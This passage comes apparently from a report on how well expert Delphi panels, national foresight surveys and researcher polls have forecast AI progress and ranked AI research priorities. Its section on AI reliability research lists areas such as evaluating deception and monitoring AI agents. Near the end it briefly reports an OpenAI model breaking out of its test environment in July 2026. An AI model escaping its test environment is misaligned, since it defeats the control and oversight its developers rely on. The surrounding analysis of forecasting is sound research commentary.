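GESDA, most of the AAAI respondents, the third Stanford panel and the AI Horizons editors all expect progress to depend on more than simple scaling. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the four exercises are not independent. Stanford's study grew out of an AAAI panel, and all four draw heavily on academic researchers, so they may share an error, as insiders did about scaling in 2021.

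### Why agreed texts tend to play safe

Suppose each member of a 17-person panel has a 90% chance of accepting a bold sentence, the members decide independently, and one objection is enough to remove it. The probability that the sentence stays in the report is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. For a vaguer sentence that each member has a 99% chance of accepting, it is 84%. Real panellists persuade one another and a chair can overrule an objector, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but drafters still have a reason to change "will" to "could" or add a condition. For example, the 2016 panel expected AI teaching to expand "provided" that schools could integrate it with face-to-face learning.

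Adding a topic is also easier than removing one, because deleting a chapter may offend the specialist who proposed it, while including it only makes the report a few pages longer. The 2019 roadmap cites health, education, science, innovation, justice and security as reasons for its agenda, and few researchers would find their work left out. Such a list is little help to a funder with money for only two areas.

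A panel's intended readers can also affect what it reports. The 2016 panel wrote for the public, industry, governments and researchers, and warned that a fearful society might slow AI's development or drive it underground. A panel with that worry has a motive to leave out alarming possibilities that some of its members take seriously.

Agreed texts can still be inaccurate, because a panel removes claims its members dispute but not errors they all share. Optimism about self-driving cars was common among experts in 2016, for example, so the bold claim that traffic jams would become obsolete stayed in the text.

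The 2016 panel thanked Barbara Grosz, who chaired the standing committee, for mediating between two "very passionate" committees, so they evidently disagreed about a lot. Publishing the votes on contested sentences would have preserved some of that disagreement. AAAI's survey did report some, showing that about a quarter of respondents did not share the majority's doubts about scaling. For CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a task force held roundtables with researchers but stated that the ideas were the authors' own, which is candid but leaves open how many of the researchers agreed.

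### Roadmaps as steering

Defenders can object that roadmaps shouldn't be scored as predictions, because they are partly arguments for spending money. If nobody funds a priority, the lack of progress on it doesn't show that the panel was wrong to recommend it. A successful roadmap can also look wrong. If a panel warns that a field will stall for lack of shared data and a ministry then pays for the data, the stall never happens.

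CCC's *Next Generation Robotics* credits two earlier roadmaps, from 2009 and 2013, with charting American robotics research and providing a measure of its progress, although they were not directly aligned with the government's National Robotics Initiative.

By that standard the 2019 roadmap did reasonably well, since its call for national infrastructure and research centres resembles what the NSF later funded. But the NSF invited proposals for its AI institutes in October 2019, two months after the roadmap appeared, so it must have begun planning earlier. It also funds the CCC. The roadmap may have strengthened the case for a programme that officials already wanted, which is useful but less influential than persuading them to create one.

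The defence has a limit, because every research priority depends on a forecast. Recommending an area assumes that money will achieve more there than elsewhere, and that companies will not do the work anyway. The call for shared infrastructure didn't depend much on which methods would succeed, and language models arguably made it more urgent by raising the cost of research. A programme to combine separately designed reasoning, vision and language systems was a much riskier choice. A funder who had expected in 2019 that large general models would soon provide many of the same abilities at private expense might have spent the money on testing and understanding those models instead.

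## Delphi forecasts of AI milestones since 1964

The Stanford panel and the American roadmap set target years that are still in the future. Most of the dates forecast in the early Delphi studies have passed, so these studies offer nearly the only direct evidence of how well experts forecast AI ten or more years ahead.

### The RAND study of 1964

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts about the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The panels were sent four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 responses per panel in each round.

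In the first round, the breakthroughs panel listed inventions that its members thought urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the answers into 49 items. Each panelist then estimated the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which that panelist gave the item a 50% chance of having arrived. In later rounds, they reported where the panel agreed, asked dissenters for reasons, and reworded items that seemed ambiguous.

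Rewording the question had a large effect on the forecast of machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. After they clarified that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Some of this apparent agreement came from asking an easier and clearer question.

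The table shows the items closest to AI. Gordon and Helmer's charts list items in order of median date, so where the table gives a range, the item's median lies between those of two dated items on the same chart.

| Item | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation | 1971–1975 | Decades late |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 40 years late. Neural networks reached this standard for major languages in the 2010s |
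| Automated searching of legal information | 1974–1979 | Right. The commercial service Lexis opened in 1973 |
| Automated office work and services displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Missed |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and planning | 1979 | Hard to judge, because "widespread" has no measure |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Partly right. Experimental programs existed, but few doctors used them |
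| Widespread robots for housework, refuse collection and sewer inspection | 1979–1990 | Missed. Most household robots in 2026 are still single-purpose machines such as vacuum cleaners |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | More than 30 years late. Programs that could read and answer such tests in general arrived in the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Partly right. Cars could keep their distance from other traffic, but driverless taxis came later |
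| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (breakthroughs panel) | Missed. Implants let some paralysed people control computers, but do not make anyone more intelligent |

The panels did well on storing and finding information, which computers of the 1960s could already do on a small scale. Their forecasts were decades too early for tasks that require a machine to understand language or handle objects in an ordinary house. People find both easy, which may be why the experts underestimated how hard they would be for machines.

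The panels were also overconfident. Three of them, including the one on automation, gave both the year by which they were 50% sure an event would happen and the year by which they were 90% sure. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the 50% year. At that ratio, a median of 1990 for the IQ machine, which was 26 years ahead, implies 90% confidence by about 2011, and that was still too early.

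Gordon and Helmer also found that the spread of answers grew in proportion to how far ahead the median forecast was. When the median was x years ahead, the quartiles were on average about two-thirds of x and five-thirds of x. For a median ten years ahead, the middle half of the answers would therefore run from about 7 to 17 years, even though repeating the questions had typically narrowed the interquartile range to five-eighths of its original width.

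The experts were also optimistic about other technologies. The study's picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon, and the median date for controlled nuclear fusion power was 1986. But they did not exaggerate every change. The population panel expected only about 5.1 billion people in 2000, roughly a billion too few.

Almost all of the automation panel thought that unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel rated ten remedies for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood, and the three ratings were highly correlated. Creating new kinds of jobs scored well on all three, while laws to protect household and service jobs from automation scored badly. The correlation may arise because governments are more likely to adopt good remedies, but the experts may also have predicted what they hoped for. Such wishful thinking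 could also affect any questionnaire that asks both how important a development is and when it will arrive.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for them since the fifth. Expert committees write hundreds of "topics", each describing an achievement, and respondents estimate when Japan or the world will realise each achievement. The surveys cover about the next 30 years and normally use two rounds.

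NISTEP's twelfth survey has about 836 topics in eight fields and looks ahead to 2055, according to its invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). Respondents also judge each topic's importance, Japan's international standing, and what the country should do first to achieve it. The eleventh survey, in 2019, had 702 topics. According to MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry, 6,698 people answered the survey's first questionnaire. Of these, 69% were from universities and 11% from companies, so even a sample this large cannot remove an error that most academics share.

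Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that repeating the question in the tenth survey's second round delayed the forecast by two or three years for about 20% of topics. This increased the error for any of these topics that arrived before the first-round date.

Since its fifth survey, NISTEP has had experts check whether topics from earlier surveys have been realised. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the check made during the ninth survey, when twelve panels classified the topics of the first five surveys as fully, partially or not realised. The panels judged about 70% of the topics to be at least partially realised.

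A topic counts as "partially realised" if part of it has come true, or if the whole topic can be considered realised from some viewpoints but not from others. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could earn partial credit for the topic "home robots that cook and clean," although most people who read the original forecast would have expected much more.

The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates the categories, using assessments made about 20 years after each survey.

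| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partially realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After about 20 years, roughly 18% of topics were fully realised and 53% partially, weighted by the number of topics, so three-quarters of the successes were partial. Yokoo notes that the share of full successes grows as topics age, so it was probably higher when the ninth survey's panels checked all five surveys. At the 20-year mark, that share fell from each survey to the next. Experts may have become worse at forecasting, but the later surveys also contained more basic research, which is harder to finish.

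Even the stricter figure does not measure the accuracy of the dates. The assessors did not compare forecast years with actual years, because it was often hard to say when a topic had come true. The later check therefore counts a topic forecast for 1985 and realised in 2008 as a success, and it counts a topic forecast for 2015 as unrealised in 2009, although its date had not yet arrived. The experts also chose the topics themselves, and nobody knows how many topics from a less carefully chosen list would have come true. The 70% figure is good evidence that the committees could identify developments worth watching, but it is little evidence on whether to trust a date ten years ahead.

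In a 2022 check of the fifth to seventh surveys, the Institute for Future Engineering added a search for published evidence on topics that assessors had judged at least partially realised. It also sent experts a questionnaire about topics it could not assess objectively. These steps make the verdicts easier to defend, though someone still has to decide how much of a topic must come true for it to count as realised.

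For some topics, the forecast date kept moving later. The 1971 survey forecast comprehensive urban traffic control for 1983, the 1977 survey for 1996, the 1982 survey for 1997, the 1987 survey for 1998 and the 1992 survey for 2003, with small changes in the topic's wording. Between the first and fifth surveys the date moved 20 years in 21, a slippage of about 0.95 on the measure applied earlier to GESDA's horizons. Successive surveys can therefore place a technology 10 to 20 years away for two decades, even though each forecast looks reasonable on its own.

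### AI in the Japanese surveys

Yokoo gives forecast years for several topics related to AI and computing.

| Topic and survey | Forecast | Assessment in 2009 | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical programming by voice (1977) | 1996 | Not realised, because of low demand | Realised. A person can describe a program aloud to an AI model, which writes it |
| Searchable electronic libraries of text, images and film (1992) | 2005 | At least partially realised | Realised |
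| Verification methods that speed up the writing of large software and eliminate errors (1992) | 2009 | Not realised, for technical reasons | Partly realised. AI has made writing software much faster, but errors remain |
| AI that imitates the brain's thought process (1992) | 2017 | Partially realised | Depends on how closely it must imitate the brain |
| A direct interface between brain and computer (1992) | 2020 | Partially realised | Realised in clinical trials |

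The assessors counted the last two among 13 topics from the fifth survey that had arrived more than five years early. This is weak evidence of early progress in AI, because researchers were already building artificial neural networks when the forecast was made in 1992, and Yokoo does not name the later system for which the AI topic received partial credit. The voice-programming topic shows that a verdict of failure can also be temporary. Demand looked low in 2009 because dictating code symbol by symbol is slow, but that reason no longer applied once models could turn an ordinary description into a program.

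In the conference paper *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025) searched the surveys for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent and found 122 topics. There were 13 in the fourth survey, 14 in the fifth, 10 in the sixth, 5 in the seventh, 1 in the eighth and none in the ninth, in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the twelfth survey.

The 2010 survey was meant to look 30 years ahead. In 2012, a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest helped start the present AI boom. Some of the survey's topics may have described AI in other words, but the committees evidently did not think the subject worth naming. Realisation rates cannot reveal such an omission, because assessors check only the listed topics. Gordon and Helmer admitted in 1964 that they could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs with a study like theirs.

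岸本 and 富澤 link the two peaks to periods of enthusiasm for AI, allowing a few years for committees to write their topics. Every survey from 1987 to 2001 included a hybrid AI made by joining integrated circuits to living cells, which is not how today's systems work. Recent topics describe specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or the search for new materials.

| Recent topic | Survey | Importance score | Situation at the end of 2026 |
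|---|---|---|---|
| Portable AI the size of a lunch box | 2015 | 83 | Realised. Phones can run language models |
| AI that understands what people say and joins the conversation | 2015 | 72 | Realised |
| AI that can teach foreign languages | 2015 | 63 | Realised |
| AI that can referee sport | 2015 | 54 | Partly realised. Machines make line calls in tennis, but people referee most sports |
| AI that drafts legal documents | 2019 | 72 | Realised, though lawyers need to check the results |
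| A society where AI is widespread and 30% of the working generation do not work | 2019 | 62 | Not realised |
| General-purpose AI that surpasses experts | 2025 | 79 | Partly realised. Models surpass experts at many tasks but not all |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests or proves them | 2025 | 72 | Partly realised, with the greatest success in mathematics |

Three of the four topics from the 2015 survey, which was designed to look about 30 years ahead, came true within 11 years. Importance scores did not distinguish the topics that came true from those that didn't. Yokoo noticed something similar in the older surveys, where topics rated low in importance tended not to come true, but some computing topics were exceptions.

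Importance ratings also respond to recent events. 小岩井 (2026), a science journalist, reports that the rating for a portable sensor for detecting infections rose from 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44 in a follow-up survey in 2021, during the pandemic. In the twelfth survey, the five topics rated most important concerned recycling in battery manufacture, floods and weather (three topics), and protecting control systems and connected devices from intruders, rather than building better AI.

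### Predictions of human-level AI

Researchers have collected older polls and individual predictions about human-level AI, but no Delphi panel has been asked the same question about it repeatedly over sixty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll from about 1972, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level.

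| Answer | Figure |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 17 |
| 50 years | 19 |
| More than 50 years | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom give these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people. Either way, the most common answer was more than 50 years. The 18 people (or 18%) who chose 10 or 20 years were wrong. Those who chose 50 years were predicting about 2022, which looks much better now than it did for most of the years since they made the forecast.

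By 2006, forecasts were more pessimistic. At a conference marking 50 years of AI research, 123 participants voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen. Only nine expected it within 25 years, by 2031. Progress in the past few years makes their forecast look far less eccentric than it did then, although 2031 has not arrived and "every aspect" is a demanding standard.

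Even enthusiasts sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who were presumably more hopeful than most researchers, when AI would reach several milestones. The median dates for a 50% chance of success were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. By 2023 language models were passing exams meant for much older students.

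These polls fit poorly with the common belief that forecasters always say AI is 20 years away. The best-known evidence for that belief comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 257 AI predictions in 2012. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI, and over a third of those timelines were 15 to 25 years long. Müller and Bostrom likewise wrote that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made.

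Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had taken the column to show who was an expert, but it recorded how people had reached their predictions, with "expert authority" as one possible method. They would therefore have counted an expert who relied on a model or an argument as a non-expert. The correction left open whether expertise improves predictions.

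The clustering may also misrepresent the whole field, because published predictions probably leave out most of the sceptics. People who expect human-level AI in 20 years have more reason to publish a prediction than people who expect it in 200 years or never. When Michie and the 2006 organisers each asked a whole group, many people chose the distant answers.

A poll can also show which methods researchers expect to succeed. In late 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs, and allowed several answers. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, while 39.6% chose neural networks, 37.3% faster hardware and 35.5% large datasets. Much of the progress since then has come from those last three, so a funder who had backed only cognitive science would have missed it.

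### Which way the errors ran

The 1964 automation panel expected machine intelligence far too early, while many researchers in the 2000s seem to have expected it too late. Both groups may have assumed that the recent pace of progress would continue. The RAND panels answered after two decades of rapid progress in computing, and those polled in 2006 answered after several decades of disappointment with AI.

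If so, nobody can correct an expert forecast by adding a fixed number of years. A planner in 2006 who had studied the 1964 results might sensibly have treated every AI date as too early, but pushing back the dates in the forecasts of that time would have made them less accurate.

The direction of forecast error also varied between fields within Japan's fifth survey. Respondents expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but assessors judged that 29 of them had been at least partially realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, where many topics also had distant dates, only one or two arrived early. AI depends on software, chips and electricity, which may not all advance faster than forecast.

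Recent evidence that milestones arrive earlier than forecast needs some caution, because early arrivals are observed before late ones. Suppose experts in 2015 forecast ten milestones for 2035, and five arrive in 2025 and five in 2045. At the end of 2026, the record would contain five early arrivals and no late ones, although the errors were balanced. Yokoo's figures have the same limitation. Of the topics forecast for after the assessment date, 20 to 30% had already arrived at least partially, but the other 70 to 80% could still arrive early, late or on time. The 1964 forecasts no longer have this problem, because nearly all of their AI dates have passed.

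## Delphi and scoring studies that rank AI research priorities

Funders also want lists of research priorities, which cannot be checked against later events as most of the 1964 RAND forecasts could. Researchers have adapted Delphi questionnaires and simpler scoring surveys to produce these lists. The organisers collect candidate problems, choose criteria, ask experts for ratings, and use a rule to turn the ratings into a ranking. How they do any of these steps can change which problem ranks first.

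### Importance and tractability

Many exercises ask about tractability, or feasibility, as well as importance, because a problem can be vital and still be a poor use of money if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

In their Delphi on how to forecast AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues first asked experts four open questions, including which research questions and methods deserved priority and which topics were neglected. They merged the answers, sent a summary back for comment, and collected ratings in the second round. The experts rated finding the best way to validate forecasts of AI progress most important, at 4.62 out of 5, followed by using forecasts to inform decision-makers, at 4.54. They rated determining how effective long-term forecasting can be at 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility.

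Participants preferred methods that combine statistics and judgement (4.52) to Delphi (3.69) or forecasting tournaments (2.99), though each rating came from only six to eight people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn against dismissing the low-rated questions, because at least one expert had nominated each of them as a priority.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, applied similar criteria to 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. This was a single survey and not a Delphi, since respondents never saw one another's answers. The team invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of papers in these areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose categories in which they had expertise and rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

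- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
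|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Evaluating deception and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.6 | 16 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 6–7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 4 |

Evaluation and monitoring scored well, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn scored badly. The definition of tractability probably explains part of this, because a team can build a test in two years more easily than it can develop a theory. Respondents considered access control as important as evaluating deception, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. A government with $500 million to spend would need to ask what that sum could achieve, and might get a different ranking. O'Brien and colleagues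 therefore list areas like access control separately as long-term opportunities.

Forecasting new capabilities took the top place on the ratings of only three people. If a fourth had rated its importance at 3, its average would have dropped from 5.00 to 4.50 and it would have fallen to joint fourth. Respondents rated about five areas each, an average of fewer than three people per area, and the team excluded 29 areas that had too few ratings.

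Many respondents were also judging their own field, and because the survey was anonymous, the team could not check whether they favoured it. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both criteria. This is a weak signal for funders, although O'Brien and colleagues consider it a strong one, because people usually work on problems they already think are important and solvable.

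Multiplying the ratings makes sense if importance measures the benefit of solving a problem and tractability measures the chance that the money will solve it, because the product is then the expected benefit. But the ratings measure agreement rather than amounts, so an area that might prevent a thousand times as much harm as another can score at most five times as high on importance.

The ranking can depend on how the organisers number the answers. Research on how language models reason scored 5.00 × 3.50 = 17.5, just above evaluation methodology at 4.14 × 4.20 = 17.4. If the team had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, the scores would have been 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.00 and 3.14 × 3.20 = 10.05, and evaluation methodology would have ranked higher.

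### Scoring against five criteria

Health researchers often use more criteria. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes a scoring method that Rudan developed for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). The organisers define the population, place and time horizon, and choose the criteria. They ask dozens of experts for research ideas, merge duplicates, and then ask the experts whether each idea is likely to meet each criterion. Experts mostly answer yes or no, and can leave a question blank if they don't know enough. Each idea gets a score between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and its overall score is the average. A funder can give some criteria more weight.

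*Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* (Song, Ekezie et al., 2026) reports an exercise that used this method. Fifty-one experts scored 155 ideas on five criteria: feasibility, potential impact on disease burden, potential to shift the research paradigm, potential for implementation, and equity. The highest-ranked ideas concerned preparing for epidemics, including outbreak prediction, early-warning systems and better diagnosis of infectious diseases.

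The weights given to the criteria can change which project ranks first. Suppose outbreak prediction scored 90, 80, 70, 80 and 50% on the five criteria, the last of which is equity, and a diagnostic tool for rural clinics scored 70, 70, 60, 70 and 90%. With equal weights, outbreak prediction ranks first, with 74% to the diagnostic tool's 72%. If the funder counts equity twice, the diagnostic tool ranks first, with 75% to 70%. When organisers publish the score for each criterion, a funder with different values can recalculate the ranking without a new panel.

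Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. The global-health exercise had 51, while no area in the AI reliability survey had more than 16. A stable ranking can still contain an error that all the scorers share.

### Ranking risks instead of research

Some panels rank risks and leave others to decide what research is needed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

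The experts answered twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific measures, then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Assuming no new measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
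|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close to justify funding one of these risks ahead of another. The estimates for catastrophe differ more, but their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 17 to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12 to 22% for competition.

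A funder could instead ask where action would help most. Pragmatic measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. That would favour work on competition, but the remedy may be regulation or an international agreement and require little research. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. They acknowledge that their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger, not the value of addressing each risk.

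Different experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 rating each one. When everyone chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Some of the gap between two risks in the severity ranking may therefore reflect who rated them. The AI reliability survey has the same weakness, since each area had its own small group of raters.

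### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for policy questions with no single correct answer. Its organisers try to bring out the range of options and the reasons people disagree, and don't need the group to agree. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred such exercises, identifies fourteen crucial decisions in designing, running and analysing them.

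Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used the Delphi method to study AI governance in Europe. They cite a 2025 review of recent Delphi studies on AI, by Alon and colleagues, to support their view that few if any had covered governance in detail. Most of the studies they found concerned particular uses in fields such as healthcare, education and manufacturing.

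Of the 203 experts invited in April 2024, 22 answered the first questionnaire. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other nonprofits, and only two came from industry. Respondents rated separately how probable and how desirable several future outcomes were. For example, 86% thought it desirable to have strong global institutions for AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely.

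This gap contrasts with RAND's 1964 automation panel, which tended to rate desirable outcomes as likely. Asking about desirability and likelihood separately can also help a funder decide where to act. A desirable outcome that is likely may happen without support, while an unlikely one may need support or may be unachievable even with it.

The form of the question also made a large difference to the European panel's answers. Many respondents stressed citizen participation in their comments, but the panel ranked it last among AI governance priorities. Ranking requires experts to choose between priorities, even if they would rate every one as important. Respondents found the ranking questions difficult, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped them from the second round. That probably made the questionnaire easier to answer but less useful to anyone who has to make these choices on a limited budget.

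In the second round, 80% of respondents opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, and 84% thought it important to give enforcement authorities enough resources. By then only one respondent was from industry, so the first figure in particular may be weak evidence of opinion among companies.

### How a threshold changes the top priority

Suppose ten experts rate the importance of three research areas from 1 to 5. The organisers keep only the areas on which the experts reach consensus, then rank those by average rating.

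| Research area | Ratings | Share giving 4 or 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Seven 5s, three 3s | 70% | 4.4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | One 5, eight 4s, one 3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| Theory of how neural networks learn | Five 5s, five 2s | 50% | 3.5 |

Studies commonly define consensus as at least 70% or at least 80% of experts giving a 4 or 5. Under the 70% threshold, protection from theft and monitoring both qualify, and protection from theft ranks first. Under the 80% threshold, only monitoring qualifies. If one expert raised their score for protection from theft from 3 to 4, it would rank first under either threshold.

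Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule for ratings of who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. In the invented example, monitoring would pass and protection from theft would fail, because three people rated it two points below its median of 5. Rules like this favour areas that nearly everyone finds fairly important over areas that most find essential and a few do not. A funder looking for neglected ideas may instead want to read the arguments behind the widest disagreements.

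Ojanen and colleagues set thresholds of 60, 70 and 80% for low, medium and high consensus. In their second round, 11 of 19 people (58%) agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, which the researchers recorded as no consensus. If one more person had agreed, the share would have been 63%, or low consensus. The researchers also counted neighbouring answers together, so their "high" consensus of 82% on whether governments would severely restrict large AI models combined 41% who thought it unlikely with 41% who were neutral.

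O'Brien and colleagues describe their 15 most promising areas as those averaging at least 4 on both criteria, but two of them have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule strictly would have left 13 areas. The area that scored 3.50, research on how language models reason, also appears on their list of important problems that are hard to make progress on.

### What happened between rounds

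Only one of the four studies gave experts the feedback and repeated ratings of a classic Delphi.

| Study | People who answered | Rounds | Could they revise their ratings after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 15, then 12 | Two | No, they rated once |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 | One | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272, of whom 214 completed every round | Three | Yes |
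| Ojanen and colleagues | 22, then 19 | Two | No, the questions changed |

In the risk study, experts saw charts of the group's answers, along with the written reasons and a summary of them. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance to save time. This probably made the ratings look more stable, because an expert in a hurry could leave the earlier answers in place. The main article gives the final ratings but not how much they changed, so readers cannot tell from it whether the feedback changed the ranking.

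Fifty-eight people, or 21% of the panel, did not complete all three rounds. If people who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, agreement could have grown without anyone changing their mind. The organisers could test for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed.

The European study had higher turnover. Ten of the 22 first-round respondents did not return, and seven new people joined. Ojanen and colleagues admitted newcomers to get a wider range of views. They saw no systematic difference between the newcomers and the 12 who returned, though with groups this small they could have detected only a large one. They also changed the questions to focus on concrete policies, so the second round adds new information but cannot show how the discussion affected anyone's opinion.

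### What could count as success

Since a priority has no outcome to score, evaluators can instead check whether funders followed the advice. In 2009 the World Health Organization presented 50 priorities from CHNRI exercises to funding bodies, and 16 of their representatives ranked the priorities and divided an imaginary $100 among them. Their preferences often differed from the researchers'. Rudan concludes that organisers should involve funders early, and expects that tracking the influence on real spending will be even harder. Even proof of influence would not show that the money went to the right research. Like the roadmaps, a priority list may also support a decision that officials have already made.

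A better test would look at what the research achieved. The tractability statement in the AI reliability survey, that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years, is already close to a forecast. A funder could draw three areas at random from the top of the list and three from the middle, give each $10 million, and ask independent reviewers to judge the progress without knowing the original ranks. This would cost $60 million, and with only six areas it could detect only a large difference between the two groups. The reviewers would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as progress in each area. Importance would take longer to judge, because it depends on harm that the research might prevent.

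Organisers can look for omissions with much less effort. Respondents to the AI reliability survey suggested 16 research directions missing from its list of 105, and by the time O'Brien and colleagues published the results in May 2025, models trained to reason at length had already created new problems. Later events can also support a rating. For example, the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 suggests that respondents were right to rate monitoring AI agents as highly important, but one incident cannot show whether the area should have ranked fourth or tenth.

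A policy Delphi could count as a success if officials considered an option or objection they would otherwise have missed. Ojanen and colleagues expected the method to suit a fast-moving field better than a Delphi that seeks consensus, but they did not test this by running both. Some of their panel's answers were forecasts, which can be checked. Only 9% of the panel thought it likely that governments would severely restrict large AI models within a few years, and Ojanen and colleagues note that events had so far supported the majority.

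The risk study also contains forecasts, with a deadline in late 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is at least 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, whether or not the risks are related. One event might count under several risks; for example, an AI-assisted cyberattack could also be an example of dangerous capabilities. If no catastrophes happened by the deadline, the panel's estimates would look too high, unless new safety measures had prevented them.

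Scoring these forecasts would still lead to disputes. The organisers defined severe financial harm as losses of up to $10 billion and catastrophic harm as losses of more than $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion would fit neither level.

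## Large surveys of AI researchers

A survey can reach thousands of experts if the organisers ask each of them only once. Respondents never see one another's answers, so they aren't pushed to agree, and the organisers learn how widely opinions differ. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its first forecasts are now ten years old, so many of the dates they covered have passed.

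### How AI Impacts collects forecasts

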